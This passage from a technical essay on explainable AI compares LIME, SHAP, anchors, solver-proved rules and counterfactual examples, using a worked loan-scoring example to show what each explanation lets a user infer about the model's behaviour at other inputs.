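A linear model is an easy test for LIME, because the correct coefficients are known in advance. Garreau and von Luxburg calculated what LIME with bins returns for such a model when the number of samples is large. If the model multiplies feature j by λj, LIME's coefficient is

λj × (mean of feature j in x0's bin − average of its means in the other bins).

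The means are those of LIME's samples. A feature that the model does not use has λj = 0, so LIME correctly gives it a coefficient of zero. In this sense, LIME identifies the features that a linear model uses.

The factor in brackets changes the size of the coefficient and often its sign. Suppose the lender's model were the linear equation 5i + 2y − 6. For income, the applicant's bin has a mean of 2 and the other three have means of 4, 6 and 8, so the factor is 2 − 6 = −4 and LIME returns −20. For years, the factor is 3 − 4.33 = −1.33 and LIME returns about −2.7. The ratio of the coefficients is 7.5 to 1 in LIME's output but 2.5 to 1 in the model. A user would need all the bin means to recover the model's coefficients of 5 and 2, and LIME does not display those means.

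The factor can even be zero. With five bins instead of four, an applicant with four years in the job would fall into the middle bin, whose mean of 4 equals the average of the others. LIME would then assign years no influence on the score, although each year adds two points. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect with a linear model of ten features and evenly spread data. With four bins, LIME gave clearly non-zero coefficients, but with five bins nearly all of them vanished for the same model and input. Garreau and von Luxburg consider this a defect, since the choice of bins should not erase a feature that matters. Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), reached a similar result for a simplified version of LIME and also showed that the surrogate's error near x0 generally stays above some positive amount.

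Much of this trouble disappears without bins. Garreau and von Luxburg cite work by Agarwal and colleagues showing that LIME's explanations are then close to those of gradient methods. In the lender's example, if LIME samples incomes and years independently and symmetrically around (2, 3), the interaction term (i − 2)(y − 3) averages out, and with enough samples the fitted equation is exactly the tangent plane, 5i + 2y − 6. But if the user switches off binning and keeps the other defaults, the samples centre on the average past applicant while the weights still favour x0, so the fitted equation is the tangent plane at a point between that average and x0.

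The user still has to convert LIME's output to ordinary units. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that LIME first rescales each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the loan data, the means are 5 for income and 4 for years, and both standard deviations are about 2.3. LIME would therefore report coefficients of 11.5 and 4.6, and an intercept of 27. Dividing the coefficients by 2.3 recovers the rates of 5 and 2, and the intercept in ordinary units is 27 − 5 × 5 − 2 × 4 = −6. The applicant can then compute any neighbour's score from the equation, which requires the intercept as well as the two coefficients.

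The R package iml contains a variant of LIME that fits its equation without bins. The R Documentation entry for *LocalModel* explains that its plots show each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value, because a negative coefficient can still raise the prediction if the value is also negative. The package has a function that applies the local equation to new data, so its output can be verifiable in the sense that users can calculate a neighbour's value. But the entry describes the surrogate as "only valid for that one point", so users who follow it have no reason to believe that value.

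### Simplicity, fidelity and coverage

Any equation that people apply to neighbouring inputs involves a compromise, which *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard et al., 2021) describes as a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage. A simple surrogate usually cannot imitate a complicated model everywhere. In a smaller region, a surrogate of the same complexity can fit better, or a simpler one can fit equally well. But shrinking the region reduces coverage, and an equation that fits perfectly in a tiny region is of little use.

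The tangent plane for the loan shows how fast the cost can rise. Doubling the earlier bounds, to incomes within 10,000 of the applicant's and years within two, raises its largest error from 0.5 points to 2, which is as much as the applicant needs for the loan. Adding the interaction term gives

10 + 5(i − 2) + 2(y − 3) + (i − 2)(y − 3),

which is correct for every applicant, because it is the lender's formula written differently. The user has exchanged a slightly simpler equation for full coverage and perfect fidelity. That is a good bargain with two features. With twenty features there are 190 possible pairs, and few people could use an equation with a term for each.

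Poyiadzi and colleagues tested the effect of coverage on a neural network that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points. They drew 2,000 random points within a set distance of x0 and fitted a linear classifier to the network's outputs, repeating this for a range of distances. In the widest region, the coefficient of the first feature was positive. In narrower regions it became negative and the fit improved, until further narrowing made little difference. They also refitted the classifier 500 times at each distance, using 200 new points each time. As the region grew, accuracy generally fell and one coefficient changed from negative to positive.

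Both signs can be right, because a feature may raise the output across the whole dataset and lower it around x0. The sign is uninformative unless the user knows which region it describes. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest letting the user view surrogates for many region sizes, rather than a single recommended size, to see where the coefficients are stable. This would help a data scientist, but a loan applicant would still need someone to choose a region and state it.

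The best compromise depends on the purpose, and Poyiadzi and colleagues complain that surrogate methods rarely come with a stated one. In their comparison of six methods, they argue that researchers proposed solutions before defining the problem. Each method draws different information from the model, so the explanations are generally not comparable, and a practitioner who gets conflicting results has no way to decide between them.

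The loan example supports the first half of this argument. The gradient gives 5 for income and 2 for years, while LIME with bins gives −23.5 and −6.2. They appear to contradict each other because the gradient describes the effect of a slight increase, while LIME compares the applicant's bin with all the others. Neither pair of numbers can be judged right or wrong until the user has chosen which of these effects to ask about.

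The second half is too pessimistic when the explanations are complete equations. Two equations for the score at incomes up to 30,000 and two to four years in the job can be compared directly by computing both for the same people and checking the results against the model. In that region, the tangent plane is never off by more than 1 point, while LIME's 7.7 is off by up to 10.3. This comparison requires each equation to have an intercept and a stated region, which LIME's standard output leaves out.

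### Was LIME meant to predict?

A defender of LIME could reply that these criticisms apply a standard it was not designed to meet. Ribeiro and colleagues define explaining a prediction as presenting text or images that provide "qualitative understanding" of how the parts of an input relate to the prediction. In their opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with medical knowledge without computing anything.

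LIME did well by this standard in their tests. They trained two kinds of readable model on product reviews so that each used at most ten features per review, and LIME found more than 90% of those features on average. In another example, a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from those about atheism was right 94% of the time on test data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. Anyone who sees those words can tell that something is wrong with the classifier without knowing an intercept.

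The defence is convincing for finding faults of this kind, particularly in texts, where the simplified features are words and no binning is used. It is weaker for tables, because bins can affect which features are listed as important as well as their coefficients. In the loan data, a feature in one of the two inner bins gets a coefficient only a third as large as in one of the outer bins, even if each unit of the feature has the same effect on the model's output. This is reasonable if "important" means that the feature sets this applicant apart from others, but misleading if the applicant uses the coefficient to decide what to improve.

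The original LIME paper also relies partly on prediction. It requires an explanation to correspond to how the model behaves near x0, which is a claim about neighbouring inputs. One of its experiments depends on such a claim too. Simulated users decided whether to trust a prediction when some features were unreliable. They removed these features from LIME's equation and distrusted the prediction if the equation's answer changed. This uses the equation to predict what the model would do with a different input, so it needs the intercept and a good fit.

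Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to x0. They note that LIME can estimate the faithfulness of its explanation on the samples and show the user this estimate. The package computes such an estimate, the R², but leaves it out of the standard list of results. A good fit would not settle which features matter, since Carmichael and Scheirer found that an explanation can predict a model's output accurately and still attribute that output to the wrong features. Reporting the R² would still give users some warning of a poor fit before they apply the equation to anyone else.

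## Can Shapley values show what a change to the input would do?

The output of LIME's equation can differ from the model's even at x0, as it did by 2.3 points for the refused applicant. Exact Shapley values always add up to the model's output. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule behind them in the 1950s. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies this rule with the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

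A player can stay out of a game, but most models need a value for every feature. SHAP therefore fills in the missing values from reference inputs. For any set S of features,

v(S) = the model's average output when the features in S have their values from x0 and the other features have the values of a reference input.

The average covers all reference inputs. The Shapley value of feature j is then

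φj = the sum, over all sets S without j, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The second bracket is the change in output when feature j switches from its reference values to its value in x0, after the features in S have already switched. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S switch before j. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average effect over every order in which the features could switch.

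In the loan example, the two features can switch in only two orders. Suppose the only reference input is (0, 0), an applicant with no income and no time in the job, who scores 0. If income switches first, the score rises from 0 to 4 at (2, 0), and the years then add 6. If the years switch first, the score stays at 0, and income then adds 10. Income gets the average of 4 and 10, which is 7, and years get the average of 6 and 0, which is 3.

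Both orders start at the reference score and end at the applicant's score, so the shares must add up to the difference between them:

the sum of all φj = f(x0) − v(∅).

Here v(∅) is the base value, the average output over the reference inputs. This property is known as local accuracy or completeness.

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) lists three common choices of reference inputs: the whole training set, the training inputs with a different label from x0, and the training inputs for which the model predicts a different class from x0's. Each choice compares the applicant with a different group of people.

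### Shares at a neighbouring input

The table gives the shares for three applicants and three choices of reference inputs. The past applicants are those from the LIME example, and their income and years are independent of each other.

| Applicant (i, y) | Reference inputs | Base value | Income | Years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| (3, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 15 |
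| (2, 4) | (0, 0) | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| (2, 3) | (4, 4) | 24 | −11 | −3 | 10 |
| (2, 3) | Past applicants | 30 | −16.5 | −3.5 | 10 |

The refused applicant can check any of these sums, but can't work out from the shares alone the score of a colleague who earns 30,000 and also has three years in the job. The colleague scores 15. Raising the applicant's 7 points for income by half, because the colleague earns 50% more, and keeping the 3 points for years gives only 13.5. The share for income does rise by half, to 10.5, but the share for years also rises, from 3 to 4.5, although the years are the same. This happens because income and years interact in the lender's formula and SHAP divides the effect of the interaction between them.

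A share does not measure the effect of removing a feature either. If the applicant's income fell to the reference value of zero, the score would drop by 10 points, not 7.

The sign of a share is even easier to misread. The same applicant gets 7 for income against (0, 0) and −11 against (4, 4), although in both cases more income would raise the score. For the lender's formula and a single reference input (a, b), the shares are

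income: (i − a) × ((y + b)/2 + 2)

years: (y − b) × (i + a)/2.

The second factor is never negative here, so a share's sign only shows whether the applicant is above or below the reference applicant on that feature. Compared with past applicants, who average four years in the job, someone who earns 20,000 gets a share of −3.5 for three years, 0 for four and 3.5 for five. Each of those extra years adds 2 points to the score, so a share of zero does not mean that a feature has no effect.

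Researchers have used Shapley values to infer what a change to the input would do. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. They used this reasoning to judge which criteria a trial could drop.

### Different models with the same shares

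Someone who knows the reference inputs might still hope to work back from the shares to the model's behaviour near x0. A small change to the lender's formula shows why this can fail. Suppose the lender subtracts y(y − 3) points from every score, so that the formula becomes

i(y + 2) − y(y − 3).

The new term is zero for anyone with no years or three years in the job. With the reference (0, 0), SHAP runs the model only at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3), and the two formulas agree at all four. Both therefore give the applicant a score of 10, a base value of 0 and shares of 7 and 3. But under the new formula, a fourth year in the job would lower the score to 8 instead of raising it to 12.

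Using more reference inputs makes it harder to find such a pair of formulas, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for a wide range of models and methods. Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness, as defined above, and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's share is the same as if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a straight line from a reference input to x0.

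The theorem treats the user as someone who has to choose between two hypotheses about the model near x0, for example that the output rises with years in the job or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution for x0. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the first hypothesis is true, that the user accepts it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the second is true, that the user rejects the first. The theorem states that

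specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A user who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than chance.

The theorem assumes that some of the reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. This is nearly always true if they come from the training data. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

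The proof constructs two models that behave differently near x0 but receive the same share. Take a model that depends only on years in the job and rises near x0. By linearity and completeness, the share for years is the output at x0 minus the average output over the reference inputs. Some of these inputs lie outside the neighbourhood, where the model's outputs can be set freely. Changing those outputs changes the average, and so the share, without affecting the model's behaviour near x0. A model that falls near x0 can be given the same share in this way, so a user who sees only the share cannot tell the two models apart.

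### How far the theorem reaches

Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures, so a single misleading pair of models is enough to prove the theorem. SHAP could still be better than guessing on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility in two further steps.

The curves axⁿ − x, with a single feature x and a random number a, are a very simple class of models. At x = 1, under a mild condition on the reference inputs, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the curve's slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

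They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test inputs per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded whether the output was higher on average when the feature was above its original value or below it. They compared these results with what a user would infer from the sign and size of each attribution. In a second task, the user had to identify the features to which the output was most sensitive.

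SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Gradients and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks but failed on others. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. The version of LIME in these tests sampled close around x0 and did not use the bins that caused most of the trouble in the loan example, so we can infer little from its results about the LIME package's default output for tables.

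The experiments suggest that the theorem matters in practice, but they test only one way of reading SHAP values, in which a larger positive value means that raising the feature raises the output. A user who knew the reference inputs could do better by dividing each share by the applicant's distance from the reference input. In the loan example, with the reference (4, 4), this gives rates of 5.5 and 3, which have the same signs as the true rates of 5 and 2. This correction can also fail, because for the modified formula with the reference (0, 0), it gives a rate of 1 for years when the true rate is −1.

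The theorem doesn't apply to gradients, which are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a small enough change, a gradient always distinguishes a model that is sensitive to a feature from one that is not. The theorem also doesn't cover users who can run the model themselves. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that these users skip the attribution and test many changed inputs directly. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to tell with over 90% reliability whether a model reacts to small changes in ten features, provided its output cannot change too quickly. A company can test its own model this way, but the refused applicant can't run the lender's model.

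### Irrelevant features with large shares

Another criticism, which does not involve neighbourhoods, comes from Huang and Marques-Silva (2023). In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, they compare Shapley values with sufficient rules. They look for sets of features that guarantee the output when fixed at their values in x0, and that lose this guarantee if any feature is dropped. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

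*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) shows how the two can conflict, using a decision tree with two features, each of which is 0 or 1.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The explained input is (1, 1), with an output of 1. As long as feature 1 stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of feature 2, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant. But if all four inputs serve as reference inputs, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0 and feature 2 has a value of 0.25. A user who wanted a different output and trusted these values would change feature 2, but the output would stay at 1.

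The average output over all four inputs is 0.75. It rises to 1 if only feature 1 is fixed at 1, and to 1.25 if only feature 2 is. Fixing feature 1 first therefore raises the average by 0.25, while fixing it second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These effects cancel, so feature 1's Shapley value is zero. Feature 2's value of 0.25 comes entirely from the order in which it is fixed first, when feature 1 might still be 0.

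Huang and Marques-Silva prove that misleading functions of this kind exist for any number of features above two or three, even when the features and the output can only be 0 or 1. Critics could object that such functions are artificial, so Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) extend the result to models with numerical outputs in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. In one family of examples, the relevant feature always gets a value of 0, while the irrelevant feature's value can be as large as one likes. The result also holds for smooth models and for models whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate, so it does not depend on sudden jumps in the output.

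The word "pervasively" in the title overstates what the proofs establish. They show that models with misleading Shapley values exist in many classes, but not how often training produces one. They also assume that features are independent and that all their values are equally likely, which is rarely true of real data. The counterexamples are strongest against the common practice of ranking features by their Shapley values and treating the top-ranked features as the reasons for the output.

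### Repairing the scores

Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to v(S), the average output that SHAP uses in the Shapley formula, rather than to the formula itself. Their 2025 paper proposes several replacements for this average. In the main one, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the same output as at x0, and 0 otherwise. For the decision tree, any set that contains feature 1 has a value of 1 and the others have 0, so feature 1 gets a share of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. They prove that under this definition a feature's share is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

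This guarantee makes the scores harder to compute. For some kinds of logical circuit, a computer can calculate ordinary SHAP values quickly, but the repaired values are NP-hard to compute, which means no known method is fast in every case. Létoffé and colleagues therefore offer a faster version called sSHAP. It replaces the model with a function that is 1 when the output is the same as at x0 and 0 otherwise, then runs the usual SHAP software on that function. They tested it on all 112 possible inputs to six small decision trees from earlier work. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and sSHAP never did. However, there is no proof that sSHAP always avoids the problem, and SHAP was already known to give misleading scores on these trees.

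Even the fully repaired scores would not help the refused applicant much. Fixing the applicant's income at 20,000 does not guarantee a refusal, because someone with that income and four years in the job gets the loan. Fixing the three years in the job does not guarantee a refusal either. Only fixing both does, so each feature gets a score of 0.5. The applicant learns that both features matter to the refusal, but not that one more year would reverse it. The repaired scores are also never negative, so they cannot indicate a direction of change.

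### A question about shares

A defender of SHAP can reply that all these criticisms judge it by a standard it was not meant to meet. Shapley values divide the difference between an output and a base value, and they do so correctly in every example above. If an applicant asks why they scored 20 points less than the average past applicant, the shares of −16.5 and −3.5 give a reasonable answer, which is that the difference is mostly due to income. Albini and colleagues note that US credit regulations require lenders to name the key factors behind an adverse decision. Dividing the difference into shares seems better suited to that task than a gradient, which would be the same for every applicant if the model were linear.

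The same reply applies to the decision tree. A value of 0.25 for feature 2 correctly averages what someone would learn from the feature's value with and without knowing feature 1. It is wrong only if read as the effect of changing feature 2.

This argument justifies the mathematics but not the way people use it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite the clinical trial study, and also published work that uses SHAP or Integrated Gradients to decide which features to adjust. The numbers come without a warning that they are comparisons with other people. A lender who gives an applicant the shares should at least state the reference group and the base value, so that the applicant knows what the comparison is.

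Linear models are an exception. If the lender used the equation 5i + 2y − 6, the shares measured against the past applicants would be 5 × (2 − 5) = −15 for income and 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 for years. An applicant who knew that the model was linear and that the averages were 50,000 and four years could divide −15 by −3 to recover the rate of 5 points per 10,000 of income. This method fails only for a feature on which the applicant is exactly average, because the share and the distance from the average are then both zero.

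The exception extends only partly to additive models, in which each feature contributes through its own curve, without interactions. If one feature changes, its share changes by as much as the output, and the other shares stay the same. But the share at x0 is a single point on the feature's curve, so it doesn't show whether the curve rises or falls from there. The curves axⁿ − x are additive because they have only one feature, yet the sign is wrong for them at least a quarter of the time. To trace a curve, a user would need explanations for many applicants who differ in that feature.

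### Choosing closer reference inputs

Several researchers have tried to make Shapley values more informative about changes to the input by choosing different reference inputs. Albini and colleagues' Counterfactual SHAP compares x0 with similar inputs that received the opposite decision. Their experiments use the 100 nearest such inputs in the training data. Because a feature's share does not show which way to move the feature, they add a direction, which is up if the neighbours' average value for that feature is above x0's and down if it is below.

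Suppose the refused applicant's nearest successful neighbours are (3, 3), (2, 4) and (3, 4), with an average score of 15. The shares are −3.5 for income and −1.5 for years, which suggests increasing both. This is more useful than a comparison with the average past applicant, who earns 50,000. It still doesn't show how much either feature has to rise, or that one more year would be enough without any extra income. The shares can also fail to give a useful direction if some successful neighbours are above x0 and others below, because their average may then be close to x0.

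Albini and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on two credit datasets and one wine-quality dataset. Each user took up to a set number of the features that counted most against them and moved these in the suggested directions until the decision changed. On all three datasets, Counterfactual SHAP led to a smaller change more often than SHAP with the usual reference inputs. SHAP doesn't suggest directions, so Albini and colleagues gave it directions based on correlations across the whole training set. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better directions rather than better shares. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how real people would act on these explanations.

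*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) proposes Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives reference inputs more weight the closer they are to x0. The shares then add up to the difference between the output at x0 and a local average, which can reverse the sign of a feature's share. In one example, the model's output at x0 is lower than at all nearby inputs but higher than the average over the whole dataset. The ordinary Shapley value is positive and the neighbourhood value is negative. A user who wants to know how x0 compares with similar cases needs the neighbourhood value.

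However, comparing x0 with its neighbours does not measure the effect of a change. If the reference inputs were spread evenly around the refused applicant, the applicant would be average on both features and both shares would be zero, even though the gradient at that point is (5, 2). Ghalebikesabi and colleagues show that all the values go to zero as the neighbourhood shrinks, whatever the slope of the model. They present their method as a complement to ordinary SHAP and suggest plotting the values for a range of neighbourhood sizes. They also warn against relying on local linear equations instead. In their example of a model that jumps at a boundary, a linear fit just to one side gives a feature a positive coefficient although the feature lowers the output there.

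*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) breaks down the difference in output between x0 and a counterfactual example that another method has already found. Suppose the refused applicant is considering a move to (3, 4), which would raise the score from 10 to 18. The extra income alone would add 5 points, and the extra year alone would add 2. The remaining point comes from the interaction between them.

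Ordinary Shapley values split that point equally, which gives 5.5 for income and 2.5 for years. Aumann-SHAP divides each change into small steps and credits each feature with the part of the interaction that its steps produce, averaged over the possible orders of the steps. For the lender's formula, this still splits the point equally. If the interaction grew with the square of the rise in income, income would get about two thirds of it. On a German credit dataset, Belahcen and Mussard report that using these steps changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases.

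The final shares can still mislead someone who makes only one of the two changes. If the threshold for a loan were 12.4, an applicant who saw a share of 2.5 for years might conclude that the extra year was enough, but on its own it would raise the score only from 10 to 12. The separate parts are more useful because the applicant can add 5, 2 and 1 to the starting score as needed to get the exact score for both changes together (18) and for each alone (15 and 12). This gives the explanation both verifiability and counterfactuality for these inputs, but not for any others. With many changed features, the list of parts would be too long to use, since ten features have 1,023 possible combinations.

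### Exact values

All the shares in the loan example are exact, which is easy with two features. With 20 features, the formula for each share covers 524,288 sets. Fast exact methods exist for models built from decision trees, but for neural networks SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample of sets. Better computation might therefore solve some of these problems.

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that calculates guaranteed lower and upper limits for each Shapley value of a neural network. It groups the sets of features and uses neural network verification to bound how much a feature can change the output within each group. It then splits the groups into smaller ones, which tightens the limits until they are as close together as the user wants. With enough time, it reaches the exact value. The time can grow exponentially with the number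 of features, although the algorithm handles far more sets than earlier exact methods could. Researchers can also use its results to check the usual estimates of Shapley values.

This is valuable to anyone who needs the shares to be right. But exact values can still mislead, as they do in Létoffé and colleagues' decision tree. The applicant's shares of 7 and 3 are also exact, and a certificate for them would be equally valid whether the network computed the lender's original formula or the version with y(y − 3) subtracted. The applicant would still not know whether a fourth year in the job would secure the loan or lower the score.

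## What can a user infer from a rule or a counterfactual example?

Sufficient rules and counterfactual examples are more direct than Shapley values because both describe the model's decision at inputs other than x0. A sufficient rule describes changes that leave the decision unchanged, while a counterfactual example describes one change that reverses it.

Under the earlier rule, the lender refuses, without exception, anyone who earns at most 20,000 and has at most three years in the job. A colleague who earns 15,000 and has two years in the job can tell that the lender would refuse them too, just by comparing their income and time in the job with the rule's limits.

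The colleague does not learn their score, which is 6, or what would get them a loan. They also can't assume that someone just outside the rule gets one. The lender still refuses an applicant with an income of 20,000 and three and a half years in the job, who scores 11. The rule's three-year limit comes from the explained applicant's own record, but at that income the decision changes at four years. A user can therefore work out the decision, but not the score, for every input the rule covers, and the rule has no counterfactuality.

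### Rules estimated from samples

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, describe a way to find such rules for any classifier. They had developed LIME two years earlier, and one of their reasons for turning to rules was that users of LIME cannot tell which other inputs a linear equation applies to. A rule applies wherever its conditions hold. They call a rule A an anchor for x0 if x0 satisfies it and

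precision(A) ≥ τ.

The precision of A is the probability that a random input satisfying A gets the same output as x0, and its coverage is the probability that a random input satisfies A. Among the rules with a precision of at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95, the method looks for the one with the highest coverage.

Both probabilities depend on where the random inputs come from. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the conditions in A fixed and draw the rest of the row from a validation dataset. For text, they keep the words in A and replace the others with random words of the same part of speech. In one example, a model rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is the words "not" and "bad".

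The search starts with an empty rule, which covers every input, and adds one condition at a time. Calculating each candidate's precision exactly would take too many runs of the model, so the method estimates it from samples. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, which is like finding the best of several slot machines by trying them. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each run of the model is a try that succeeds if the output stays the same. The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower limit for each rule's precision and takes its next samples from the rule that looks best and its closest rival. It keeps the ten best candidates for the next round, so a single unlucky choice does not decide the result. It accepts a rule as an anchor once the lower limit is above τ, which leaves a chance, set at 5%, that the rule's true precision is below τ.

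In the loan example, suppose the samples come from the same past applicants as before. The lender refuses 77% of those who earn at most 20,000, but only 33% of those with at most three years in the job. Neither condition is precise enough alone, but together they have a precision of 100% and cover 4.7% of applicants.

A wider rule, for applicants who earn at most 20,000 and have at most five years in the job, would also pass. It covers 7.8% of applicants, and the lender refuses 97% of those. If both rules were among the candidates, the method would choose the wider one. The refused applicant would then read that people with their income and up to five years in the job are almost always refused, although one more year would secure the loan. The exceptions all have more than four years in the job, or exactly four years and the highest income the rule covers, so they lie along the boundary the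 applicant wants to cross. A precision of 97% is good enough for predicting the decision for a random member of the group, but it is a poor guide for someone planning a change.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors with simulated users on three tabular datasets, with three models for each. A user who applied each anchor only where its conditions held predicted the model's output correctly 93.4% to 99.7% of the time. A user who applied LIME's equations to every input was correct 65.7% to 81.0% of the time. The anchors' higher precision came with lower coverage, since an average anchor applied to only 1.1% to 28.6% of the test inputs.

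An anchor's coverage is lowest near a decision boundary. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model gives a man a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000. The anchor for this prediction has nine conditions, including his country, race, marital status, age band and occupation. It shows little more than that the case is close, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME's equation may be more helpful there. They also note that two anchors with different predictions can apply to the same input, since each allows some exceptions.

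### Rules that a solver proves

A rule without exceptions requires a proof. Huang and Marques-Silva's sufficient sets, which served earlier as a standard for judging Shapley values, are of this kind, but their guarantee covers every possible value of the other features, however far from x0, which often makes the sets large. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, limit how far the other features can move. For a neural network f, they look for a set A of features such that

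|f(x) − f(x0)| ≤ δ

for every input x that has the same values as x0 on A and differs from x0 by at most ε on the other features. For a classifier, δ is zero, so the class may not change at all. They also require A to be minimal, which means that freeing any one of its features would allow a different output.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm goes through the features one by one. At each step it uses a solver to check whether the output stays the same for every change of up to ε in the current feature and the features already freed. If the solver proves that it does, the current feature stays free. If not, the solver returns an input with a different output, and the feature goes into A. Wu and colleagues point out that each of these inputs is a counterfactual example. A user therefore gets a proved rule and, without extra computation, one counterfactual example for each feature in it.

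On images of handwritten digits, the proved explanations include some background pixels as well as the strokes. The network's classification of a digit as a 2 depends on certain background pixels being black, because white pixels there could turn the 2 into a 0 or a 3. People tend to overlook these background pixels.

The explanation depends on the order in which the algorithm visits the features. Suppose the applicant's income can change by up to 3,000 and their time in the job by up to eleven months. If the algorithm starts with income, the solver proves that changing income alone cannot reverse the refusal, since 23,000 with three years scores only 11.5. When time in the job can change as well, the solver finds a counterexample, because 23,000 with three years and eleven months scores 13.6, so the explanation is "three years in the job". If the algorithm starts with time in the job instead,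 the explanation is "an income of 20,000".

Both explanations are correct and minimal. The first means only that no permitted change in income would change the decision while the years stay at three. However, Wu and colleagues call the features outside A "irrelevant", and an applicant who received only this explanation could easily conclude that income did not matter.

### A counterfactual example and its neighbours

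Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, write the method of Wachter and colleagues as a search for the input c that minimises

loss(f(c), target) + λ × distance(c, x0).

The first term is large if the model's output at c is far from the output the user wants. The second is large if c is far from x0, and λ sets the balance between them.

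Suppose the distance from the refused applicant's input is the sum of the changes, with one year in the job counting as much as 10,000 of income. The closest input that secures the loan is (2.4, 3), which requires 4,000 more income and lies at a distance of 0.4. The alternative (2, 4) lies at a distance of 1. If a year counted only as much as 3,000 of income, (2, 4) would be closest, at 0.3. The lender or its software has to choose how to weight a year against income, and this determines whether the applicant receives an example with more income or one with more years in the job.

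The formula does not guarantee that the lender would approve c. With the squared difference as the loss and λ = 0.5, the search would settle on an income of 23,900 and a score of 11.95, which the lender would still refuse, because gaining the last 0.05 points would increase the distance term more than it would reduce the loss. A user can detect this by running the model once on c, and a smaller λ brings the score closer to 12.

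One run of the model is also enough to confirm that (2.4, 3) gets the loan, but the result applies only to that input. A colleague with the same income of 20,000 but only two years in the job might also aim for 24,000, and the lender would refuse because (2.4, 2) scores 9.6. The examples (2.4, 3) and (2, 4) both score exactly 12, but a user can't calculate the score at (2.4, 2) or any other input from either of them.

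If a user knew that extra income and extra years never lower the score, they could turn each example into a rule for acceptance. Everyone with at least 24,000 and at least three years would get the loan, and so would everyone with at least 20,000 and at least four years. But this guarantee depends on the added knowledge about the model. Under the earlier variant of the formula, which subtracts y(y − 3) points, (2.4, 3) would still score 12, but (2.4, 4) would score only 10.4.

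More examples give the user more choice. Mothilal and colleagues use DiCE, which looks for several counterfactual examples at once and adds a term to the formula that rewards differences between them. It might offer the applicant (2.4, 3), (2, 4) and a mixture, such as an income of 22,000 with about five and a half more months in the job. All three lie on the boundary, so the applicant can see that income and years can replace each other to some extent, but still has to guess how much of one makes up for the other elsewhere.

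### Necessity and sufficiency

Rules and counterfactual examples are closely related, although they have different uses. A contrastive reason is a smallest set of features that can reverse the decision if they change while the others stay fixed. For the refused applicant, {income} and {years} are both contrastive reasons, because changing either feature alone can secure the loan. A rule that guarantees the refusal must fix at least one feature from every contrastive reason, because otherwise changing the remaining features could reverse the decision. In this case, the rule must fix both income and years.

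Contrastive reasons also determine which sets of features are sufficient. With the narrow limits of 3,000 and eleven months, changing either feature alone cannot reverse the refusal, so the only contrastive reason is {income, years}. Holding either one fixed is then enough to guarantee the refusal, which is why the solver could arrive at two different explanations. A person who knew every smallest sufficient set could work out every contrastive reason, and vice versa. They would learn which features to hold or change, but not how much to change them.

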